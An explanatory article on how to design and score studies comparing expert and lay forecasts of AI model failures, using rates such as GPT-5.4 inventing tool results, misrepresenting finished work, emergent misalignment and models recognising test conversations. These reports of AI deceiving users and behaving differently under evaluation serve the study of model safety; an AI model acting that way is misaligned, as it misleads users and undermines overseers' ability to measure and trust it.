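# Accuracy of expert and non-expert forecasts of AI model failures

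## What a forecast of a model failure is, and who counts as an expert

A forecast of an AI model failure is a probability or rate of failure that someone states before learning the outcome. A model fails when its output or action breaks a standard set in advance, for example when it gives a wrong answer, produces disallowed content, or gives the user a false account of what it did. Developers need such forecasts when they decide whether to release a model, and users make them informally whenever they trust an answer without checking it. There is little direct evidence on whether AI safety researchers, red-teamers (people who search for inputs that make a model fail) and subject specialists forecast failures better than people without their training.

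A week before releasing a chatbot, a developer might ask two people how often it will deceive users about its tools, for instance by reporting a search result that it made up. One is a red-teamer who has spent a month provoking the model into doing this. The other is an ordinary user who has talked to the previous version every day for six months. Each estimates the number of failures per 100,000 replies.

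The red-teamer and the user are invented, but the quantity is real. OpenAI tracked it for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports 206.8 such replies per 100,000. The rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.2, was 65.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of three. The OpenAI team made its own forecast by simulation, without any human guess. The researchers took real conversations with the older model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. This gave a forecast of 198.2 per 100,000. The number was therefore predictable from the right evidence, but it remains open whether the red-teamer or the user would have come close.

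### Forecasting, finding, recognising and explaining

Red-teamers look for failures. Finding one proves that at least one input produces it, but doesn't show how often ordinary users will type anything similar. To measure this gap, Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common in the next release. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Predictions based on these difficult prompts got the direction right in 7 of those cases, while predictions from a simulation on ordinary conversations got it right in 12. For extremist content, the difficult prompts produced no failures in any of the models, although the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

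That comparison of two sets of prompts shows that prompts chosen for having broken a model are a poor guide to failure rates. It doesn't show that red-teamers are bad forecasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million, but a determined red-teamer might still find it, which is a good reason for OpenAI to run simulations alongside red-teaming.

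Recognising a failure differs from forecasting one, because a forecaster must give a numerical estimate before there is an output to judge. Participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) mostly said that they could tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. These self-reports may be unreliable, because fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from the people who evaluate an answer (*Plausibility as Failure*, 2025). People who recognise errors well probably have an advantage as forecasters, because they have missed fewer past failures.

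Explanations made after the fact are easy to confuse with forecasts. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. This explanation may well be right and may improve the next forecast, but it did not make this one more accurate.

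Whether a prediction counts as a forecast depends more on what the forecasters know than on when they make the prediction. The OpenAI team froze its final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, so they still count as forecasts. However, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) points out in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* that people who "predict" the past know many other things that have happened since, and that testing them this way measures their explanations more than their predictions.

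### Four targets

The narrowest forecast is whether a model will get a particular question wrong. Users face this problem with every request. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who see language models write poems and answer intricate questions can wrongly conclude that the models won't make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Researchers have tried to correct this by teaching users a model's failure patterns. Stringham and colleagues propose judging such teaching by whether users can then anticipate the model's errors, which tests single-case forecasting.

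A rate, as in the opening example, is an average over many single cases. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that reply *i* fails, the expected rate over *n* replies is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*. A person can therefore be good at forecasting single cases and still get the rate wrong because they don't know what users ask. A forecaster who put 0.2% on every reply from GPT-5.4 would have been almost exactly right about the overall rate of invented tool results, but could not have told a user which reply to distrust.

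Other forecasts concern whether a behaviour will exist at all, such as whether a certain kind of training will lead a model to fake its searches. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a forecaster working before that release had no earlier rate to extrapolate and would have had to think of the behaviour first. Williams and colleagues registered a forecast of this type, that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic at or above roughly 3 cases per 100,000 replies. Their audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. The forecast leaves open the possibility of rarer behaviours, and the statistics rest on the assumption that the audit catches any new type that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

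The broadest target is an event in the world, such as an AI-caused harm above a given size by a given date. Such an event depends not only on the model's behaviour but also, to a large extent, on who deploys the model, what it has access to, and whether anyone notices in time. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman (2024), an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much one person's forecast can vary with the method, using her own estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. She arrived at 16.1% when she multiplied her probabilities for six successive conditions, following a report by Joe Carlsmith, and at 1.7% when she split the question into motive, means and opportunity, as a colleague had done. A good record of forecasting failure rates would be weak evidence of skill at this sort of question.

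### Kinds of expertise

The word "expert" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person with one kind often lacks the others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in AI safety research that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. A study that recruits "AI experts" may therefore include few experts in AI safety.

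AI safety researchers study how training produces behaviour that nobody wanted, so they may have the best chance of predicting a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. But someone who has worked for years on deceptive systems may expect deception too readily. The survey's respondents also fell into two clusters, those who view AI as a controllable tool and those who view it as an uncontrollable agent. A forecaster from either cluster could easily let that view influence their answer to a mundane question about invented search results.

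Red-teamers know a model's weak spots first-hand, but they don't know how often it fails in ordinary use. After a month of attacks, they can easily recall failures, nearly all from conversations designed to produce them.

Knowledge of the subject matter is a different kind of expertise. A pharmacist can tell which questions about dosage are easy to get wrong, and will catch errors that other users miss. But she may judge difficulty by human standards. Most people find arithmetic easier than writing a poem, and the misplaced trust that Stringham and colleagues describe comes from applying that ranking to a language model.

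Another kind of expertise is skill at forecasting itself. Superforecasters are generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and Hickman says the best of them are willing to take in evidence against their own view. Superforecasters are also likely to ask for the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs across all cases of that kind, and this would protect them from the red-teamer's mistake. Their weakness is that they don't know how AI models work, so they may not realise that a change in training has made last year's base rate useless.

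Long use of a model gives a person a sense of ordinary conversations that professionals may lack, but it is based on a small sample. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, a user who gets 20 replies a day would meet an invented or misreported tool result about once every three and a half weeks. At the GPT-5.2 rate, it would be once every eleven weeks. A month of use is too short to tell these rates apart, even for someone who notices every case. Some participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* became more cautious after noticing errors, but caution doesn't give them an accurate estimate of the error rate. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) planned to have 300 people predict GPT-4o's choices. It collected data on their experience with AI tools but registered no hypothesis about its effect, which seems right for now.

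Many studies on forecasting model failures test lay people, but few test safety experts, and very few give both groups the same questions. Initial expectations about their accuracy therefore have to come from older research on other subjects.

### What research outside AI leads one to expect

The best-known work is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. On a typical question, the expert divided ten points of likelihood among three possible outcomes. The main result was that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a mechanical rule that predicted more of the same,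 according to Dan Gardner and Tetlock's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011).

The comparison with non-experts doesn't support the common claim that this result proves expertise worthless. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins notes that the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. They were no better inside their own field than outside it. Gardner and Tetlock place the point of diminishing returns near the knowledge of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, beyond which doctorates and professorships add almost nothing. Style of thinking mattered more than specialisation. Experts who drew on many sources and doubted themselves ("foxes") did better than those who applied one big idea everywhere ("hedgehogs").

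Two objections limit what this result shows. Collins relays the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that hard questions with a fixed set of answers make random guessing look better, and that experts would have stood out more if some of the options had been obviously silly. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no public winner. He and his colleagues concede that the study wasn't designed to bring out people's best performance. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite the book as a reason for ignoring experts.

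Tetlock's next project did reward performance. His team won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011. Each year the team moved its top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite groups. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following year, as it would have if they had just been lucky, so forecasting skill is real and lasting. The tournament did not settle whether that skill matters more than subject knowledge. Hickman cautions that Tetlock's original study never compared experts with superforecasters, and that later comparisons with intelligence analysts are disputed because of how researchers combined the individual forecasts. She also gives a single example of a former US diplomat with long experience of China who became a superforecaster but did badly on questions about China, at least at first.

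Another problem is that skill at forecasting events of moderate probability may not extend to very rare ones. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's organisers picked questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. The failure in the opening example has a rate of 0.2%, and several others that OpenAI tracks are far rarer.

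The closest thing to a direct test of specialists against the public is a forecasting study from the pandemic. The Forecasting Collaborative gave 86 teams of social scientists 39 months of US data on up to 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts from May 2020 to April 2021. A sample of 802 lay people made the same forecasts from the same data. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The scientists were significantly more accurate on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, polarisation, and explicit and implicit gender–career bias), but in a stricter Bayesian analysis the evidence of an advantage was substantial only for life satisfaction.

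UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* summarises a separate set of studies in *American Psychologist*, which collected one-off predictions early in the pandemic. In those studies, experts were no more accurate than lay people, and often less so. Members of the public had expected the scientists to do best.

The differences among the 86 teams in the first round and the 120 in the second are more useful here than the average. Teams did better if a member had published on the topic or had entered a forecasting competition before, though each factor accounted for only about one per cent of the variation in accuracy. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. In the first round, scientists who built the historical data into their forecasts did better than the public, but those who relied on theory or intuition alone did not.

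Similarly, when Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that each model failure would occur as often as in the previous model, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Its advantage was in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where its error was smaller in 8 of 11. A human expert would also have to show an advantage on the rates that are about to change. The pandemic results are not encouraging, because many of the scientists' forecasts stayed close to the last figures they had seen and missed most badly in the first six months, when the world had changed.

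## Setting up the questions and the groups

Before collecting forecasts, the organisers of a comparison have to settle what counts as a failure, which replies to check and how many, who or what labels them, and where to set the threshold for calling a forecast correct. Without these details, nobody can score a forecast such as "The model will lie about using tools". After the release, a critic could claim to have been right because of one invented search result, and the developer could dispute this by pointing to a million honest replies.

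### From a vague claim to a question

The word "lie" implies an intention to deceive, which nobody can observe in a reply. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI models, recommends defining a behaviour in one to three sentences of observable criteria and listing similar behaviours that the definition excludes. For tool use, a failure could be a reply that claims the model used a tool it did not use, or that reports a result different in substance from the one in the tool's log. If a search returned false information and the model reported it accurately, that would not count.

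A category's exclusions can change its rate a great deal. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report a rate of 206.8 per 100,000 replies for "lying about tools". They track calculator hacking (35.2), false claims to be working in the background (8.3) and misrepresenting finished work (259.1) separately. A forecaster who took "lying about tools" to cover all four would have been predicting a rate of up to about 509, depending on how many replies fell into more than one category. That forecaster would look much less accurate than someone who read the phrase narrowly, even if both understood the model equally well.

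Questions about failure rates also need a rule for counting refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of eight kinds of misbehaviour, uses two rules. In tests for dangerous content, a refusal counts as a good reply and stays in the total, while in tests for hallucination or flattery it is excluded because it leaves nothing to check. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and fails on 12 of the others, its failure rate is 12% under the first rule and 20% under the second.

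A usable version of the tool question might read like this:

> Researchers will draw 100,000 replies at random from GPT-5.4's conversations in ChatGPT between day 7 and day 21 after its release, excluding business accounts and conversations with file attachments. A reply fails if it claims that GPT-5.4 used a tool it did not use, or reports a result that differs in substance from the one in the tool's log. A named version of a grading model, using a published prompt, will read the conversation, the log and GPT-5.4's reasoning, and label only the last reply. Will it label more than 130 replies as failures? The question is void if fewer than 100,000 eligible replies exist.

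The wording is invented, but the threshold of 130 is twice the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.2. The question therefore separates people who expect a sharp deterioration from those who expect little change. By OpenAI's measure, the answer would have been yes. The organisers should also ask forecasters to estimate the rate, because someone who expects 140 and someone who expects 2,000 would both answer yes.

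### Choosing the cases

If the forecast is about what users will encounter, the cases should be a random sample of real use. Such a sample can still exclude some users. Williams and colleagues left out enterprise customers, programmers using the API and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, among others. Forecasters need to know about these exclusions, or some of them will imagine a different population.

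Outsiders can't draw such a sample, but they can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write the last reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting failure rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough for questions about which of two failures is more common, but not for the question above, whose answer depends on whether a rate doubles.

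Hand-written tests are cheaper and can reach situations that rarely come up in ordinary use, but models can often distinguish them from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of those in every set of tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that detects a test may behave differently in it, so a forecast can be right about the test and wrong about how the model behaves with users.

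The tests may also contain mistakes. Gupta and colleagues went through the 150 scenarios of DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, and found 27 in which at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that the model was supposed to lie about. In one, a client asks a junior associate to show the tax authority a certificate for a charitable donation. The donation never happened, but only the grader's notes include this fact. A careful forecaster who read the prompt would expect an honest model to present the certificate, and could not know that the grader would call this deception.

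If the question is whether an attacker can produce the failure at all, the test cases should be adversarial prompts. The organisers then have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the attackers' skill.

Whatever the source of the questions, picking individual prompts after seeing the answers can inflate the failure rate. The best documented case concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues reported 20% misaligned answers on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the figure was 6%. Using eight striking questions is a reasonable way to show that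 an effect exists, but a forecaster who hasn't seen them can't be expected to guess how striking they are.

A small set of questions can also miss failures. Domingues and colleagues put the same eight questions to models trained on insecure code and got a rate of 0.00, averaged over eight models. On their own benchmark of 3,202 items, the same training moved the rate of discriminatory answers 18% of the way from its original value to the worst possible one. Across all 104 combinations of model and training data, though, the eight-question rate tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour well (a rank correlation of 0.84). The eight questions would therefore be adequate for forecasting which of two models got worse overall, but not for forecasting which kinds of misbehaviour increased.

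### Fixing the grader

Reading 100,000 replies by hand is impractical, so another language model usually grades them, and the grading settings affect the outcome that forecasters are trying to predict. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers while varying the version of the grading model, how they combined its scores, and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as a failure. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

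*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post on a replication attempt, gives a wider range of misalignment rates for one model trained on risky financial advice. GPT-4o labelled 39 of 396 answers as misaligned (9.85%). On the same set of answers, GPT-OSS labelled 23 of 400 (5.75%) and Llama-3.1-8B labelled 2 of 400 (0.50%). The author checked 100 answers by hand and found Llama far too lenient, so the lowest rate mostly reflects a weak grader. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-OSS is still large enough to decide who wins a forecasting contest.

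Part of the disagreement is about the definition. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, looked at answers that a standard grading prompt had marked as misaligned. A model trained on fiction had answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and models trained to write database queries had replied to ordinary users in code. When Hao and Andrews told the grader what each model had been trained on and asked it to ignore echoes of that training, the rates fell. One of the researchers behind the original study replied in the comments that this matters more for comparing how much emergent misalignment different models have than for establishing whether there is any. Similarly, a change of grading prompt can alter the answer to a forecasting question about how often a failure happens without altering the answer to one about whether it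 happens at all.

Strong graders sometimes agree closely. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared three graders on models trained with medical and financial data, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.90 with a newer OpenAI model and 0.76 with a Gemini model. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four graders reached 0.65 on a related measure, and a model's rate of appropriate answers varied by up to about 20 percentage points depending on the grader. But the ranking of the four medical models stayed the same whichever grader the researchers removed. When graders differ mainly in strictness, it is safer to ask forecasters which model will fail more often than to ask them for a failure rate.

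The total number of passes can stay nearly the same even when many individual rulings change. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies wargaming practice to AI grading, a panel of AI judges changed 40 rulings but moved the number of passes by only 8. This would barely affect the accuracy of a forecast of the total, but forecasts of the 40 individual cases would switch from right to wrong or the reverse. Under the least structured grading method, running the same judge again changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another company's judge.

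Human experts' judgments also vary. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same 10 incidents from written reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on joint labels. Their initial agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. Ten incidents are too few to estimate agreement precisely, but these results suggest caution about questions such as "Will a serious AI incident occur by December?" If two specialists disagree about how serious a past harm was, the organisers need several independent reviewers and a tie-breaking rule that forecasters should see in advance.

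For the tool question, it would be sensible to use two graders from different companies, check both against a few hundred hand-labelled replies, and state beforehand which one decides if they differ. *Correct, Don't Delete* similarly required a new main grader to reach a correlation of at least 0.9 with the old one. At least one grader should be a model that the organisers can download and keep, because a question can't be resolved as written if its grader is no longer available. The blog's author, for example, could no longer get the version of GPT-4o that the earlier researchers had used on Microsoft's Azure service.

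### Trials, thresholds and freezing

At GPT-5.4's rate, 1,000 random replies contain about two failures involving tools, and 10,000 contain about 21. A count of 21 typically varies by four or five by chance. With 100,000 replies, the expected count is 207 and the typical error is 14, or 7%, which is small enough to distinguish a doubling of the rate from a tripling.

With a fixed list of prompts, the number of runs per prompt also matters, because a model can fail on one attempt and pass on the next. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured how much a scenario's safety score varied as the number of runs grew. Most of the gain in stability came between one run and five, and after ten the score was steady to within roughly one point out of 100. Extra runs don't make up for too few prompts, because they only add evidence about the prompts already on the list.

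The grader's threshold is easy to overlook when writing a question. Studies of emergent misalignment commonly have a grader score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and count scores below 30 as failures. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tried thresholds from 20 to 40 on 509,453 graded answers. In over 96% of the training runs, the direction of change was the same at every threshold. The choice of threshold is therefore unlikely to change the answer to a question about whether a model will get better or worse, but a question about the failure rate needs to state the exact threshold and whether a score equal to it counts as a failure.

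The measurement dates also need to be set in advance. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, possibly because OpenAI changed the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) during that time. Without set dates, whoever resolves the question could change the answer by choosing which fortnight to count after seeing the results.

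All of this should go into a public registry with a time stamp before the first forecast arrives, along with the code and the input figures. The inputs matter because errors in them can change the result. OpenAI's team registered its plan, hypotheses and forecasts, but after looking at the outcomes it discovered that it had copied one earlier rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and had miscalculated the baseline from difficult prompts. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was. After the corrections, the simulation beat that baseline in six of nine categories instead of eight, and the team stopped calling the result confirmatory. A trial run on made-up outcomes by someone outside the team might have caught both errors in time.

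### Crossing expertise with access

To separate the effect of training from the effect of inside information, the organisers need four groups. They should randomly divide both the experts and the lay forecasters into people who get only public facts and people who also get internal information, such as logs or unpublished test results. If they only compared a developer's safety staff with members of the public and the staff did better, nobody could tell whether the staff did better because of their training or because they had seen the logs.

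Suppose that the average errors, on some scale where lower is better, come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Public facts only | Internal information added |
|---|---|---|
| Lay forecasters | 24 | 21 |
| Experts | 22 | 15 |

With public facts alone, experts score 2 points better than lay people (24 − 22). This comparison is the relevant one for a regulator deciding whether to consult outside specialists, and the only one that the pandemic study of social scientists could make, since both groups there worked from the same data. Access to the logs improves lay people's scores by 3 points (24 − 21) and experts' scores by 7 (22 − 15). Experts therefore gain 4 points more, as one would expect if reading logs takes training. A gap of zero would mean that the logs help both groups equally, and a negative gap would suggest that the experts already knew or had guessed much of what was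 in them.

The difference between staff and the public is 24 − 15 = 9 points, but there is no single correct way to divide it between expertise and access. Adding expertise first attributes 2 points to expertise and 7 to access, while adding access first attributes 3 to access and 6 to expertise. The table also shows that lay people with the logs (21) did slightly better than experts without them (22). In that case, publishing more data would improve forecasts more than hiring outside specialists.

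Randomly assigning access makes it possible to estimate its causal effect within each group. Expertise can't be assigned, and experts also differ from lay people in education, motivation and practice with numbers. A third group of specialists from an unrelated field would help show how much of the experts' lead comes from general ability. The experts should also come from outside the company that made the model, since its employees have inside knowledge and so can't serve in the group given only public facts.

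The organisers need to select the internal information carefully. If it had included OpenAI's simulated rate of 198.2, anyone could have copied that number and been within 5% of the outcome, and the study would have measured willingness to copy. Forecasters without internal access should get a packet of public material of the same length, so that the effect of extra reading time isn't mistaken for a benefit of access. Lay readers may also need a glossary. The organisers must decide whether to test what lay people gain from raw logs or from explained ones, because explanations will probably narrow the gap between the groups.

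Everyone answers the same questions in random order and earns a bonus for accuracy, under a rule where giving an honest probability earns the most on average. A single prize for the best forecaster would encourage people with little chance of winning to give extreme numbers, because doing so could improve their odds. Participants get no feedback until all forecasts are in. Otherwise, a lay forecaster who learns that one failure tripled will adjust all later answers, and the study will measure what people learned during it instead of what they knew beforehand.

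The extra gain to experts is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it combines the random error of all four groups. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of σ in their errors, the standard error is σ√(2/*n*) for the difference between two groups and 2σ/√*n* for the difference between two gains. Estimating the difference between gains as precisely as the difference between groups therefore takes twice as many people in each group. Experts are scarce, so it may be better to give each forecaster internal information on a random half of the questions and compare their forecasts with and without it. This only works if information about one question reveals nothing about the others.

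### How such a study goes wrong

Some experts will have already seen the results in a draft, a talk or a conversation with a colleague, and may not remember where their estimate came from. One sign of this is that experts beat non-experts on results that existed when the forecasts were made, but not on later results. Another is that experts with only public facts do as well as experts with internal information. Asking each participant about prior exposure helps, but it's safer to use questions about experiments that nobody has run yet.

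A study can also go wrong if the organisers pick results that surprised people. Suppose experts would predict 80 of 100 experiments correctly and lay people, by guessing, would predict 50. If the organisers keep only the 20 that the experts got wrong, the experts score 0 and the lay people about 10, even though the experts know far more. A survey about emergent misalignment alone runs this risk, since the finding became well known partly because it was unexpected. The sign of this problem is that informed forecasters all miss in the same direction and do worse than they would on a random selection of experiments from the same field. Organisers can avoid it by registering the experiments first and using all of them, including those with unsurprising results.

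When participants can choose what to answer, the groups answer different questions. Specialists may take the hard ones in their own field while lay people stick to familiar ones, and the difference in average accuracy then reflects the questions as much as the forecasters' skill. Applying the rule "same rate as last time" to each group's questions shows whether one set was harder to forecast. If the rule is off by a factor of three on the experts' questions and by a factor of 1.2 on the lay group's, the experts had the harder task. Comparing the groups only on questions that both answered is fairer, though it may leave few questions.

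Rare failures make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If forecasters judge 500 individual replies at GPT-5.4's rate of invented tool results, the expected number of failures is one, and there's about a 36% chance of none. Somebody who answers "no failure" every time will then score almost perfectly, and so will nearly everyone else. If experts and lay people all score near the best possible value, and so does this strategy, their similar scores aren't evidence that they are equally good. The organisers can instead choose the replies so that half of them are failures, and tell the forecasters so. This tests whether forecasters can distinguish a reply that will fail from one that won't, but not whether they know how rare failures are, so the organisers need to ask about the rate separately.

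## Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets five wrong. Before seeing any answers, three people state the probability that each one will be wrong. Forecaster A says 5% every time. Expert B says 40% for ten of the questions, and the model gets four of those wrong. B says 1% for the other ninety, and the model gets one of those wrong. Expert C picks out the same ten questions as B, but says 80% for those and 30% for the rest. C could be a safety researcher who knows where a model is weak but overestimates the chance of failure everywhere. Whether C is a better forecaster than A depends on the scoring rule.

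### Percentage correct

The simplest score is the percentage of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. A and B never put the chance of failure above 50%, so in effect both predict that the model will get everything right, and both score 95%. C predicts ten failures, of which four happen, and misses one, for a score of 93%. B therefore scores no better than A, even though B located four of the five failures and A located none, and C scores worse than both.

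Meteorologists have known about this problem since 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that Finley reported more than 95% of them as correct. He issued 2,803 forecasts, only 100 of which called for tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. A critic soon pointed out that Finley would have been right about 98% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado. His forecasts still contained information. *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, scores them 36% above chance on a measure that allows for lucky agreement.

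Many model failures, such as GPT-5.4's invented tool results, are rarer than Finley's tornadoes, which makes percentage correct even less informative.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score uses the stated probabilities themselves. If *p*ᵢ is the probability given to case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the case fails and 0 if it doesn't, the score over *n* cases is

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

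A perfect forecaster gets 0. Answering 50% to everything gets 0.25 (Lu, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*). For B, the four failures forecast at 40% add 0.36 each, the six false alarms add 0.16 each, the failure forecast at 1% adds 0.98, and the other 89 cases add almost nothing. The total over 100 cases is 3.39, so B's score is 0.0339. A gets 0.0475 and C gets 0.125.

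Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by saying something they don't believe. If a case will fail with probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says, so the best choice is *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Percentage correct is not strictly proper because it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*), so someone who believes the probability is 5% can say 49% and get the same score.

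The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also strictly proper. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and averages the negative logarithms:

Log loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Under the log loss, A scores 0.199, B 0.122 and C 0.435, the same order as under the Brier score. The two rules differ most on forecasts near 0% or 100%. If B had said 0.01% instead of 1% for the ninety safer questions, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.0339 to 0.0340. The log loss would have risen from 0.122 to 0.159, and the one missed failure would have contributed more than half of that total. A forecast of 0% for that question would have made the log loss infinite.

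Log loss is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, which is mostly an advantage when forecasting rare failures. A developer with millions of users needs to know whether a failure happens once in 100 replies or once in 10,000, and the Brier score hardly distinguishes the two. But under log loss, one careless forecast of zero can determine which group scores better if the failure then occurs, so organisers who use it should announce the lowest probability they will accept. Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work. If they rank the groups differently, the reason is probably a handful of extreme forecasts, which the organisers can list.

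### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score combines two abilities, and C has only one of them. To separate them, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. For group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all forecasts, *p*ₖ the stated probability and *q*ₖ the proportion that failed, and let *ȳ* be the overall failure rate. Then

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

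The first term is miscalibration, the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' failure rates differ from the average. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula from the average score within each group, (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ). Averaging the last part over all groups gives uncertainty minus resolution.

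In the example, uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for everyone. A has no miscalibration and no resolution. B and C both have a resolution of 0.0136, because they sorted the questions into the same two groups. B's miscalibration is practically zero, while C's is

0.1 × (0.80 − 0.40)² + 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.011)² = 0.0911

Most of that (0.075) comes from the 30% forecasts on the ninety ordinary questions. The 80% forecasts contribute less, though they look more alarming, because there were only ten of them.

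Someone who always states the overall failure rate gets a score equal to the uncertainty term. A forecaster therefore beats that constant guess only if resolution exceeds miscalibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an artificial example in which an event has one of six equally common probabilities, from 5% to 55%. The forecaster states the lowest five exactly but says 100% when the true probability is 55%. Miscalibration is 0.034 and resolution is 0.029, so exaggerating one forecast in six is enough to make the forecaster do worse than a constant 30%.

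Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score can be split in a similar way. C's log loss of 0.435 splits into 0.199 for uncertainty, minus 0.076 for resolution, plus 0.313 for miscalibration.

Forecasters who may give any number from 0 to 100 rarely give the same one twice, so organisers have to group nearby numbers, and the choice of groups can change the result. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the calibration of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 groups, the three plots looked very different. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains why leaving the numbers ungrouped doesn't help. If no two forecasts are equal, each group contains one case and has a failure rate of 0 or 1, so every forecaster appears to have perfect resolution.

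Small samples inflate both miscalibration and resolution, even when the groups are natural. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts each, the usual formulas overstated both terms by about 0.003 on average, roughly a tenth of their true values. If experts answer fewer questions than lay people, the experts will tend to look worse calibrated and better at telling cases apart than they are. Corrected formulas remove most of this bias.

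### Ranking the cases

Resolution depends on how common failures are, which makes it hard to compare across studies. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination and does not depend on this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half.

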